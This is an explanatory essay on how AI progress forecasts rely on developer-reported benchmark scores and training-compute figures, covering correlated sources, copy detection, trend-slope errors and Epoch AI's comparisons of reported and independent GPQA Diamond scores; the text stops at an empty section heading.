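# Source dependence in AI progress data: developers' own reports and independent replication

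## How AI progress data is made, and what a report adds when it shares a source

Forecasts of artificial intelligence usually start by fitting a growth rate to a trend series and extending it into the future. A trend series is a set of dated measurements of one quantity, such as test scores, the computing power used in training, or a company's revenue. AI developers supply many of these measurements, and a figure that appears in several places may come from a single measurement. A forecaster who counts each appearance as separate confirmation will trust the trend too much. If the error in the figures grows or shrinks from year to year, the fitted growth rate will also be wrong.

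### From the test run to the forecast

Much of the data comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for marking answers, so anyone can compare models on the same material. One of the best known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 academic subjects, according to *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan (2024). GPQA Diamond is a much smaller and harder set of graduate-level science questions.

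Before the AI company Anthropic releases a model, its staff run benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond on it. Their software gives the model each question with a set prompt, then collects and marks the answer. The software, prompts and tools together are called the harness. The company then publishes the scores in a model card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its test results. Anthropic's addendum to its Claude 3 model card gives two GPQA Diamond scores for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a new version with the same name came out that October). The model scored 59.4% with no worked examples and an instruction to reason before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). It scored 67.2% on the same questions, nearly eight points higher, when the staff gave it five worked examples, drew 32 answers to each question and counted the most common one.

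A figure published by the company that built the model is a developer report. For the October version, Anthropic's developer report was 65%.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, keeps a public database of benchmark results. It gathers some of them from official leaderboards and other primary sources and produces the rest by running the benchmarks itself. Its staff ran GPQA Diamond on the October version 16 times and got a mean of 55%, give or take 3 points. This is an independent run, meaning a new test of the model by someone other than its developer. Epoch attributes the ten-point gap from the developer's score to differences in settings. It cannot say which ones, because people who run benchmarks often do not publish their prompt or their temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are). A gap that wide is unusual on this benchmark, where Epoch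 found most developers' scores close to its own.

A good database also keeps each figure's provenance, meaning who produced it, how, when and from what. Epoch AI stores the prompt, answer and score for every question in its own runs. For figures from elsewhere, the record is usually just a source and a link.

Epoch AI then combines the scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the GPQA Diamond scores come from Epoch's own runs, so the index does not use Anthropic's 65%. For MMLU, Epoch relies on developer reports. Anthropic's model card gives a score for that benchmark too (90.4% for the June version). The index therefore relies on Epoch's own tests for one benchmark in Anthropic's table and on developers for another. According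 to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, Epoch fits the index to all the data at once, so new results can slightly shift a model's value even when its own results have not changed.

An analyst then plots the index values against release dates and fits a line, often through the models that were leading at the time. This step can add more data from developers' own reports. For example, when Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, it supplemented its own database with scores from release announcements and leaderboards.

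The forecaster comes last, extending the line and often translating it into something easier to picture, such as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures time horizons, and Epoch AI estimated that a gain of 5 index points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index came out. A forecast that models will complete week-long tasks by a certain year may therefore depend on somebody's choice, several steps earlier, between one answer per question and 32, even though the forecast no longer shows that choice.

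People who say they have "checked" such a figure may mean quite different things. Epoch's 16 runs are a replication, meaning a new measurement of the same quantity with newly collected data. A reanalysis is a new calculation on data somebody else collected, so it will miss most errors made in collecting them. A replication can miss errors too. Epoch and Anthropic used the same GPQA questions, so a mistake in the answer key would have distorted both scores in the same way. A shared source is a run, test, evaluator or disclosure that two or more reports rely on.

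### What developers want, and what they know

Developers have an interest in high scores, and they can make their models look better without printing anything false. They choose which benchmarks to show. Chan points out that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and he wonders whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four, though he cannot show that it did. Developers also choose the settings. OpenAI reported an MMLU score of 88.7% for GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting and put it next to rivals' scores without it. Under the same method as the rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) notes that Google similarly compared a Gemini Ultra score from an elaborate prompting scheme with a GPT-4 score from a plain prompt with five examples.

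Chan thinks the specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct, and that the problem is what the companies chose to compare. He thinks fraud is rare and does not accuse the companies of it.

Nor does the interest always point upwards. When the ability in question is a dangerous one, a company would sooner report a low score. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan objects that the company treated the stages as five separate hypotheses, which set the bar for significance five times higher, although they are all parts of one task. Added together, he writes, the improvements were significant. (That is a reanalysis: the data remain OpenAI's.)

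A developer knows best how to get full performance out of its model, and an outsider can easily get less. Google's PaLM often did worse with chain-of-thought prompting, according to Chan, while most models do better with it. An evaluator who gives every model the same prompt to be fair will therefore underrate some of them. Formatting can also lower scores. In Epoch AI's runs of GPQA Diamond, Yi-34B-Chat scored 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because the marking software gave no points for answers in the wrong format. The model's developer would probably have fixed this. Outsiders' methods also differ from one another. Epoch AI compared several published implementations of GPQA and found different wordings, system messages and temperatures in nearly all of them.

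External researchers cannot test some models, so the developer's report is the only source of results for them. Epoch has no results of its own for models that a company uses only internally, and Chan mentions that external researchers can no longer test code-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model.

A developer's figure is probably close to the best result anyone can get from the model, while an outsider's run under default settings is probably closer to what the model does without special effort. Either can be the right figure to use, but mixing them in one series causes problems.

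### How much one more report is worth

Suppose that n reports give a value for the same quantity, each with a random error of variance s², and that the errors of any two reports have correlation r. How precise is the average of the reported values?

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances in it. Here there are n variances of s² each and n(n − 1) covariances of rs² each. Dividing the sum by n, to get the mean, divides its variance by n². Hence

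variance of the mean = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

For fully independent reports r is 0, and the variance is the familiar s²/n. To find how many independent reports would be as informative as the n dependent ones, call that number m, set s²/m equal to the expression above and solve:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

The effective number of reports is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of reports and r is the correlation between them. For five reports with a correlation of 0.8, it is 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8) = 5/4.2, or about 1.2. The four additional reports together add about a fifth as much information as one independent report. More reports would add little, because as n grows the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

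| Correlation r | 2 reports | 5 reports | 20 reports | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The ceiling exists because each report's error has a part common to all the reports, with variance rs², and a part specific to that report, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging shrinks the specific parts, since some are too high and some too low, but leaves the common part unchanged.

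The idea goes back to Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They showed, mainly for normally distributed errors, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, with upper bounds on precision that "tend to be remarkably low". In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) set out to explain intuitively why one more correlated expert usually adds very little, a result they called surprising.

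Correlations of 0.8 are not unusual. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed some two hundred works on the subject, including a study of three people whose balance of payments forecasts had correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. If their errors were as closely correlated as their forecasts, the three were equivalent to between 1.03 and 1.16 independent forecasters. Another study in the review applied the Clemen and Winkler model to forecasts of gross national product and concluded that a second econometric forecast was not worth obtaining. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) fitted the same kind of equal-correlation model to a survey of professional economic forecasters and again found that the gains diminished sharply as the crowd grew.

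The main finding of Clemen's review is that combining reports improves accuracy, often by a lot. The improvement comes from differences between the reports. In the balance-of-payments study, combining the human forecasts with simple statistical models worked better than the individual forecasts, apparently because the models used information that the people had not considered. For AI data, this suggests that one measurement by a different evaluator using different tasks is more useful than many more runs of the same test.

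The formula's weak point is r. Economists can estimate it from decades of forecasts and outcomes, but Clemen reports that even then, combinations that relied on estimated correlations tended to do badly. A new AI model is released only once and its true score is never known, so r has to be a judgement about how the reports were produced. It is 1 if they quote the same run, lower if different people ran the same questions, and lower still if they used different tests. The formula also assumes that all reports are equally good and all pairs equally dependent. An effective number of 1.2 is therefore best read as "hardly more than one".

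Dependent reports also tend to agree with one another because they share errors, and this agreement makes them look precise. If each report has a standard error of s and the errors of every pair have correlation r, the reports scatter around their own average with a variance of only (1 − r)s². For example, if s is 4 points and r is 0.8, five scores will typically differ from their average by about 1.8 points. An analyst who treats them as independent will compute a standard error of 0.8 points for the average, but the correct value is about 3.7.

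Adding more reports does not reduce a bias that they all share. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, at 43% in the easier tiers and 40% in the hardest. If a faulty problem earns no points for correct work, a perfect mathematician would score about 57% on the easier tiers, whoever ran the test. Epoch now rescales the old scores so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%, which it could do only because somebody had checked the problems.

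### Copies, and how shared mistakes reveal them

For copied reports, r = 1 and the formula gives n/n = 1, so any number of copies is worth one report. The copier measures nothing, so the copy repeats both the random error of the original run and any bias from its settings.

Developers commonly copy scores from other documents into their model cards, usually openly. When Anthropic presented Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model's 86.8% on MMLU with 86.4% for GPT-4. Chan traced the GPT-4 figure to OpenAI's own announcement of March 2023, so both companies had published a number that only OpenAI had measured. Chan does not find this unreasonable, and Anthropic added a footnote about higher scores that others had obtained. But OpenAI had since replaced the original GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo, which did better than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. In the later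 Anthropic addendum, the columns for OpenAI's and Google's models include reference numbers, so readers can trace the scores to other documents. If someone copies the scores into a spreadsheet without those references, a single measurement published by two companies will look like two separate measurements.

Copies make a plain average less accurate. Suppose that four of five reports repeat one run and the fifth comes from a separate run of the same quality, where s² is the variance of a single run's error. The average puts four fifths of its weight on one run's error, so its variance is (16 + 1)/25 of s², or 0.68s², and the five reports are worth about one and a half independent reports. Dropping three of the four copies and averaging the remaining two reports lowers the variance to 0.5s², which is worth exactly two.

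Often a report gives no reference to follow. Computer scientists encountered this problem on the web, where false news can spread from site to site. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions an obituary of Steve Jobs that appeared while he was alive. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) shows how to infer copying from the data alone. In its example, five sources state where five database researchers work. One source has all five right, while another gets three wrong and is copied by two more, which add errors of their own. A majority vote then gives the wrong employer for three of the five researchers, because the copies outnumber the correct answers.

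Their solution relies on the fact that a question usually has one true answer and many false ones. Two sources may agree on the true answer without copying, but they seldom arrive at the same false answer independently. Shared mistakes are therefore strong evidence of copying, as when two exam papers contain the same odd error.

In the model of Dong and colleagues, an independent source is wrong with probability ε, and each question has k possible wrong answers, all equally likely. Two independent sources then give the same true answer with probability (1 − ε)² and the same false one with probability ε²/k. If one source copies each answer from the other with probability c, the chance of a shared false answer rises to cε + (1 − c)ε²/k. With an illustrative error rate of 0.2, ten possible wrong answers and a copying rate of 0.8, a shared false answer has a probability of 0.004 if the sources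 are independent and about 0.16 if one copies. Each shared false answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40. A shared true answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and an answer on which the two sources differ divides them by 5. If one pair of sources in ten involves copying, five shared true answers raise the probability of copying from 10% to about 22%. If one of the five shared answers is false, the probability rises to about 90%.

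Finding the copiers requires knowing which answers are false, which in turn depends on knowing who the copiers are. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate each from the other, repeating the process to refine both. They give a copier's answer a reduced vote instead of discarding it, because copiers sometimes check a value or add their own. An answer from a source that copies from one other source counts as 1 − c of a vote, or 0.2 with the numbers above.

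The basic formula does not show which source copied the other. To infer this, the method also compares each source's accuracy on the shared values with its accuracy on the rest of its data. A source is more likely to be the copier if the two differ greatly.

Unlike data on employers, benchmark scores vary even between honest measurements. Epoch's 16 runs of Claude had an uncertainty of 3 points, and two separate runs will seldom agree to a tenth of a point. Two reports that give the same score to the decimal are therefore suspicious, especially if the score is for a model version that the developer has since replaced. However, the method needs many values per source, since a single number cannot settle much. It also cannot detect a shared source that isn't visible in individual values, such as two teams' use of the same generous harness.

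### Errors of level and errors of slope

A forecaster needs to know the rate of progress more than the level of ability, and an error can affect one without the other. Suppose the leading models' true ability grows by 10 points a year on some index, and the reported values are too high by an amount that may or may not stay the same.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | Measured slope per year |
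|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 100 | 110 | 120 | 10 |
| Inflation constant at 3 | 103 | 113 | 123 | 10 |
| Inflation rising from 2 to 5 | 102 | 113.5 | 125 | 11.5 |
| Inflation falling from 3 to 0 | 103 | 111.5 | 120 | 8.5 |

The measured slope is the true slope plus the yearly change in the inflation. In the third row, that is 10 + (5 − 2)/2 = 11.5. If the inflation is constant, the measured slope equals the true slope, however large the inflation is.

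An error in level still makes a forecast wrong, but only by a fixed amount of time. If scores are inflated by a constant 3 points and grow by 10 points a year, the trend line reaches any given threshold 0.3 years too early, a little under four months. An error in slope gets worse the further ahead the forecaster looks. By Epoch's rough conversion, 5 index points equal one doubling of the time horizon, so growth of 10 points a year means two doublings a year, which multiplies the horizon by 64 over three years. If inflation instead rises by 3 points over two years, measured growth is 11.5 points a year and the forecast multiple is about 119, nearly twice as large.

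Score inflation could change over time for several reasons. Developers may try more prompts and more attempts per question as competition grows, which would make the trend line steeper. A database may also switch from developer reports to independent runs. If the early scores were inflated, progress then looks slower than it was, as in the last row of the table. On a test with a maximum score of 100%, inflation has to shrink as scores approach the maximum, because no score can exceed it.

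A shared source can improve estimates of growth. If one evaluator tests this year's model and last year's with the same harness and questions, most of the error common to both scores cancels when an analyst subtracts one from the other. The variance of the difference is 2s²(1 − r), where s is the standard error of each score and r is the correlation between their errors. At r = 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.63s, against 1.41s for two unrelated measurements. So although five reports on one model provide almost no confirmation when they share a source, a series from one evaluator is a better guide to growth than a series from unrelated ones. This holds only while the evaluator changes nothing, because a change in method shifts every figure that depends on it at once.

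The effect of an error on a trend line also depends on the scale. The faulty FrontierMath problems multiplied every score by about 0.57 rather than adding a fixed number of points, so a true gain of 20 points would have appeared as 11.4. On a plain percentage scale, this flattens the slope. Analysts plot quantities that grow by a steady percentage, such as the computing power used in training, on a logarithmic scale, where a constant factor only moves the line up or down. If every estimate of training compute were double the true value, the doubling time would still be right.

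## Training compute: a trend that rests on what developers disclose

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each one an addition or multiplication. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as the model processes text in pieces called tokens. Larger models and longer texts require more operations. Models trained with more compute have generally performed better, so forecasters treat compute as one of the main inputs to AI progress. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

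That growth rate comes from Epoch's dataset of AI models, which held 3,545 models in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that ranked among the top ten by training compute when it came out. A model without a compute estimate cannot be ranked, so missing disclosures affect both which models count as frontier and the values on the chart.

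An entry covers the final training run and any earlier model it builds on, but not the experiments that came before. For example, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5, counting experiments.

### Two ways to count the same run

If a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch enters that number. If not, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main ways to work it out.

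One is to count the operations. To process a token, a standard model multiplies and adds roughly once for each parameter, which makes 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, so the total is 6:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Some newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula takes only the active ones.

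The other method starts from the hardware:

compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation.

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. Memory and network delays usually limit it to 30–50% in large training runs. Developers often don't report it, so Epoch has to assume a value based on similar models. This is why Epoch prefers to count operations where it can.

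Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is open enough for both calculations. Meta's paper on the model reports 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, which gives

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This matches the entry in Epoch AI's list of the largest models. For the hardware method, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million hours of work on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format. Meta reports utilisation of 38% to 43%. At 40%, the result is

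(30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The two results differ by about 16%, but both rely on Meta's own figures for tokens, chip-hours and utilisation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If Meta had overstated tokens and chip-hours by 50%, both estimates would be 50% too high and would still differ by about 16%.

The hardware estimate is also circular. Engineers calculate this kind of utilisation by multiplying the operations the model needs per token by the tokens processed per second, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. Multiplying the result by peak speed and training time gives back the operation count. If the utilisation figure were an exact average over the whole run, the two methods would give the same answer by definition. Their agreement therefore shows little more than that Meta's figures are consistent with one another. Outsiders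 can count the model's parameters because Meta let anyone download it, but they cannot check how many tokens it was trained on.

### What the confidence labels mean for a growth rate

Epoch labels each record by how uncertain it is. Its data page describes "Confident" records as accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" ones within a factor of 30, in either direction. Epoch AI's *Changelog* says these ranges have been 90% confidence intervals since June 2024, and it lists no later change to them up to its last entry in July 2025. So even if Epoch judges its uncertainty perfectly, about one record in ten should fall outside its range. The label describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a compute figure may be more certain than its label suggests.

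A factor of 3 is a wide margin for a "Confident" record, but it hardly shows on a logarithmic chart that spans many powers of ten. It can still distort the measured growth rate. Suppose true compute grows 4x a year for four years, or 256-fold in all, and an analyst calculates the growth rate from only the first and last models. If the last estimate is too high by a factor of 3, the measured increase is 768-fold, and the yearly growth rate comes out at the fourth root of 768, or about 5.3x. If it is too low by a factor of 3, the rate comes out at about 3.0x.

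Fitting a line through many models reduces the effect of one bad estimate, but it helps much less when several recent estimates share an error. The table gives the measured annual growth when the true rate is 4x per year. The last two columns assume 17 evenly spaced quarterly models and an ordinary straight-line fit to the logarithms.

| Overestimate | First and last models only | Line fit, last model wrong | Line fit, last four models wrong |
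|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 5.3x | 4.4x | 5.3x |
| 10x | 7.1x | 4.8x | 7.2x |
| 31x | 9.4x | 5.2x | 9.6x |

If the compute estimates for four of the 17 models are wrong, the trend line is about as far off as if it had been fitted to only the first and last points. Errors shared by the newest models' estimates are a realistic worry, because developers have stopped publishing the inputs to these estimates and Epoch has had to use other methods.

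An analyst who projects the mistaken 5.3x rate for four more years, starting from the inflated last point, ends up 9 times too high.

### Fewer developers publish the inputs

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its training compute, so Epoch's estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. In 2024, however, several companies disclosed for the first time how many operations and what hardware they had used to train their main models. They gave this information to the Stanford-led team that runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scoring of what AI companies disclose.

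*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that training compute was among the topics on which companies were most opaque. AI21 Labs had disclosed 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Of the 34 points for disclosing the resources behind a model, which cover data and labour as well as compute, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most 3, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. The average score across all topics fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. That drop overstates the change in behaviour because Wan and colleagues made some criteria stricter, kept only 9 of the 100 unchanged, and assessed a different set of companies. These changes do not affect the comparison between AI21's 2024 and 2025 compute disclosures.

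For individual models, Epoch's list of those above 10²⁵ FLOP shows how little the developers publish. It runs to mid-2025 and has 33 models. The evidence for them breaks down as follows:

| Evidence for training compute | Models |
|---|---|
| Developer published the compute itself | 1 |
| Calculated from parameters and dataset size | 7 |
| Estimated from hardware, cost, statements or benchmark scores | 17 |
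| Judged to be above 10²⁵ FLOP, with no number given | 8 |

The only published figure is for Inflection-2, from Inflection AI. Epoch thought another 22 models were probably below the threshold but could not rule them out.

Disclosure has not recovered since. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026*, warns that nobody can fully substantiate recent comparisons between American and Chinese models because developers have not directly reported the training compute of the American ones.

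OpenAI recently published a different measure of its training progress, a chart of perplexity for its models up to GPT-6.2, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The chart is useful and captures efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. But it is still a developer's own report, and outsiders would struggle to compare it with other companies' figures because perplexity depends on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens. They also cannot convert perplexity into a compute figure without knowing how efficient the training was.

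### How Epoch estimates closed models

For closed models, Epoch uses whatever evidence it can find. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", which limits how much chip time the company could have bought. For Mistral Large, Epoch divided a known training cost by a cloud provider's rental price. It based its figures for xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3 on training time, available hardware and statements from the company and Elon Musk. Some other entries in the dataset are based on leaks.

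Some of these estimates depend on others. Several use GPT-4, which Epoch puts at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as a reference point. Epoch's entry for Claude 3 Opus cites that model's similarity to GPT-4. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch raised this to 10²⁵ because the model did better than Inflection-2, whose compute Epoch knew. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch reasoned upwards from its figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had inferred from benchmark scores.

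Inference from benchmark scores, which Epoch calls imputation, contributed to about nine of the 33 entries. Epoch takes models with known compute and fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score on each benchmark. For a closed model, it uses these curves to estimate the compute that would normally produce the model's scores, then takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch hid the known compute of some models and tried to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵, while the true value was 3.8 × 10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 times the true value.

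An average error of 2.2 is respectable for a method that needs no information about the training run. But Epoch could only test it on models whose developers had disclosed enough to provide a "true" value, such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and companies that keep their compute secret may train differently. The method also brings developers' benchmark scores into the compute series, where a forecaster might not expect them.

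Imputation also increasingly overestimates the compute used by newer models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. This would make the compute trend look too steep. For this reason, Epoch gave no imputed figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also gave none for "reasoning" models such as o1, which do extra computation when they answer. Epoch tells users to leave imputed values out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, since the results would partly reproduce the curve Epoch used for the imputation.

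This caution leaves gaps at the end of the series, where a forecaster most wants data. The largest training run Epoch names is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI released that model in 2025, and its run was still the record in Epoch's September 2026 research summary, which gives no higher estimate for any closed model from 2026. The summary may lag behind the dataset, as its total number of models is smaller than the one Epoch had counted in June. Still, a forecaster who relies on it has no figure for GPT-6 Astra or the latest Claude models, and a trend "to the present" would end with a 2025 run.

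### One dataset behind many charts

Several charts of training compute growth use the same data, from Epoch. The AI Index credits Epoch for its charts of training compute by sector and by country. Our World in Data, a widely used site for long-run statistics, redraws Epoch's series, and Dror Poleg's *Frontier training compute* uses Epoch's dataset to plot the highest estimate to date. According to Epoch, the UK government and major policy institutions also cite its research. The data is free to reuse with credit, but all these uses count as one source when checking whether the trend is right.

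Charts that copy Epoch's data can differ slightly if they use snapshots from different months. Stanford took its snapshot on 12 February 2026, and Epoch keeps adding old and new models and revising its estimates. A reader could mistake the differences between charts for a sign of separate measurement.

Wording can further obscure where compute figures come from. The AI Index observes that parameter counts have stopped appearing but that training compute "can be estimated independently". The United Nations University's summary of the Index refers to "independently estimated training compute". Epoch is independent of the developers and does its own calculations, but it often relies on the developers' figures. When it multiplies a company's parameter count by the company's token count, it is reanalysing a developer report, whereas "independently" suggests that somebody has measured the training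 run again.

Forecasts also start from the same data. Epoch AI's report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolated trends in compute, power and data. Epoch also used compute estimates to project how many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, with scenarios ranging from tens to hundreds. If an official report cites the AI Index for the past trend and one of these forecasts for the future, both citations depend on the same dataset.

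### Evidence from outside the developer

A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips, a building and a great deal of electricity, and parties other than the developer record some of this. Epoch tracks AI data centres through satellite images and permits, and estimates their number of chips and power capacity. Under the formula in its documentation, an H100 draws up to 700 watts, which is multiplied by about 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by about 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. Each chip therefore needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, and a 100-megawatt site could run about 73,000 H100s.

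A data centre's computing capacity sets a ceiling on what a company could have trained there. Epoch's September summary describes an Amazon site for Anthropic in New Carlisle with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, such a site could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, and could match the estimated compute of Grok 4's training run in three weeks. Satellite images can't show whether the chips were used for such a run or for answering customers' questions. The ceiling can rule out a claimed run that would have needed more chips than the developer had, but it is too high to test most plausible claims.

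The data-centre set is also incomplete. The Epoch analysis *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that it included only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, although Epoch looked for the largest sites first and thinks it has missed few of those.

Chip sales cover more of the total. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that Epoch built its sales database from financial reports and analysts' estimates. (An H100-equivalent is the amount of other hardware that matches the speed of one H100.) Chipmakers' accounts are a second source because AI developers do not write them. They show how many chips exist, but working out who uses them takes further estimation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. That share includes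 research and serving customers, so it too gives only an upper bound on the size of a training run.

Trade statistics offer a useful check because the exporting and importing countries record the same goods independently. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

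Company accounts can also serve as a check. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Epoch AI took their spending on research compute from the listing documents. These are still the companies' own figures, but a company has more to lose by misstating them to investors than in a blog post. Energy use would be another good check, since it limits how long a given set of chips can have run. But Stanford HAI lists ten companies that disclose none of the key environmental information, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

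Physical evidence is more useful for testing the reported growth rate of training compute than for estimating the compute used in any one run. In Epoch's data-centre series, the largest site's capacity doubles every 7 months, or grows about 3.3x a year, though the series includes sites planned up to 2028. The computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Both rates are well below the 5x a year for training compute, but they don't necessarily conflict with it, because a developer can train for longer, link several sites or give one run a larger share of its chips. Each of these has a limit, so if chip supply keeps growing at 2.5x a year, training compute cannot grow at 5x indefinitely.

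## Developers' benchmark scores compared with independent runs

Developers' benchmark scores are much easier to check than their compute figures, because anyone with access to a model can run a benchmark on it, while outsiders can rarely repeat a large training run. Two projects have compared reported scores with independent runs across several companies. One found almost no difference, and the other found that developers' scores were five points higher on average.

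### Epoch's check on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores with its own for eight models on GPQA Diamond, which has only 198 questions. It chose each developer's best performer among the models it had tested.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
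| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

The last column gives the z-test result, which is each gap divided by the standard error of Epoch's score. If the two scores differed only by chance, z would fall outside ±1.96 about one time in twenty. None of the eight results came close to either limit, and Epoch concluded that systematic over-reporting is rare.

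But a test like this easily misses a moderate bias. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a gap has to exceed 5.3 points to be statistically significant. If a developer inflated its score by 3 points, the test would detect it about one time in five. It would miss even a 5-point inflation more than half the time.

Pooling the eight gaps gives a more sensitive test. Their mean is +0.7 points, with a standard error of √58.5 / 8, or about 0.96 (the square root of the summed squares of the individual errors, divided by eight). The 95% interval runs from −1.2 to +2.5 points, which rules out an average inflation of 5 points but not one of 2.

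For one of the eight "self-reports", Epoch used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed, because Mistral published no GPQA score for its model. That model has the most negative gap. Without it, the mean gap rises to +1.1 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +3.1.

Epoch's standard errors are probably too large for comparing its scores with developers' scores. Epoch usually runs GPQA Diamond 16 times per model, and over 16 runs the randomness in a model's answers should contribute at most 0.8 points to the error. Yet the standard error for Claude Opus 4.1 is 3.2 points. Most of that must reflect the choice of questions, since a different set of 198 could have been easier or harder. Anthropic and Epoch used the same set, so this error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. However, Epoch's test leaves out the randomness in the developer's own runs, which does not cancel.

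The spread of the gaps gives another estimate of the error. Without Mistral, the remaining seven gaps have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, so their mean has a standard error of about 0.4 and a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.1. By this calculation, developers reported slightly higher scores on average than Epoch obtained. But seven gaps is a small sample, and with Mistral included the interval again contains zero.

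The result also depends on which models Epoch chose. Epoch chose Opus 4.1 to represent Anthropic rather than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a ten-point gap. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the mean gap would have been 1.7 points and one of the eight tests would have been significant (z = 3.3).

### A wider audit and a wider gap

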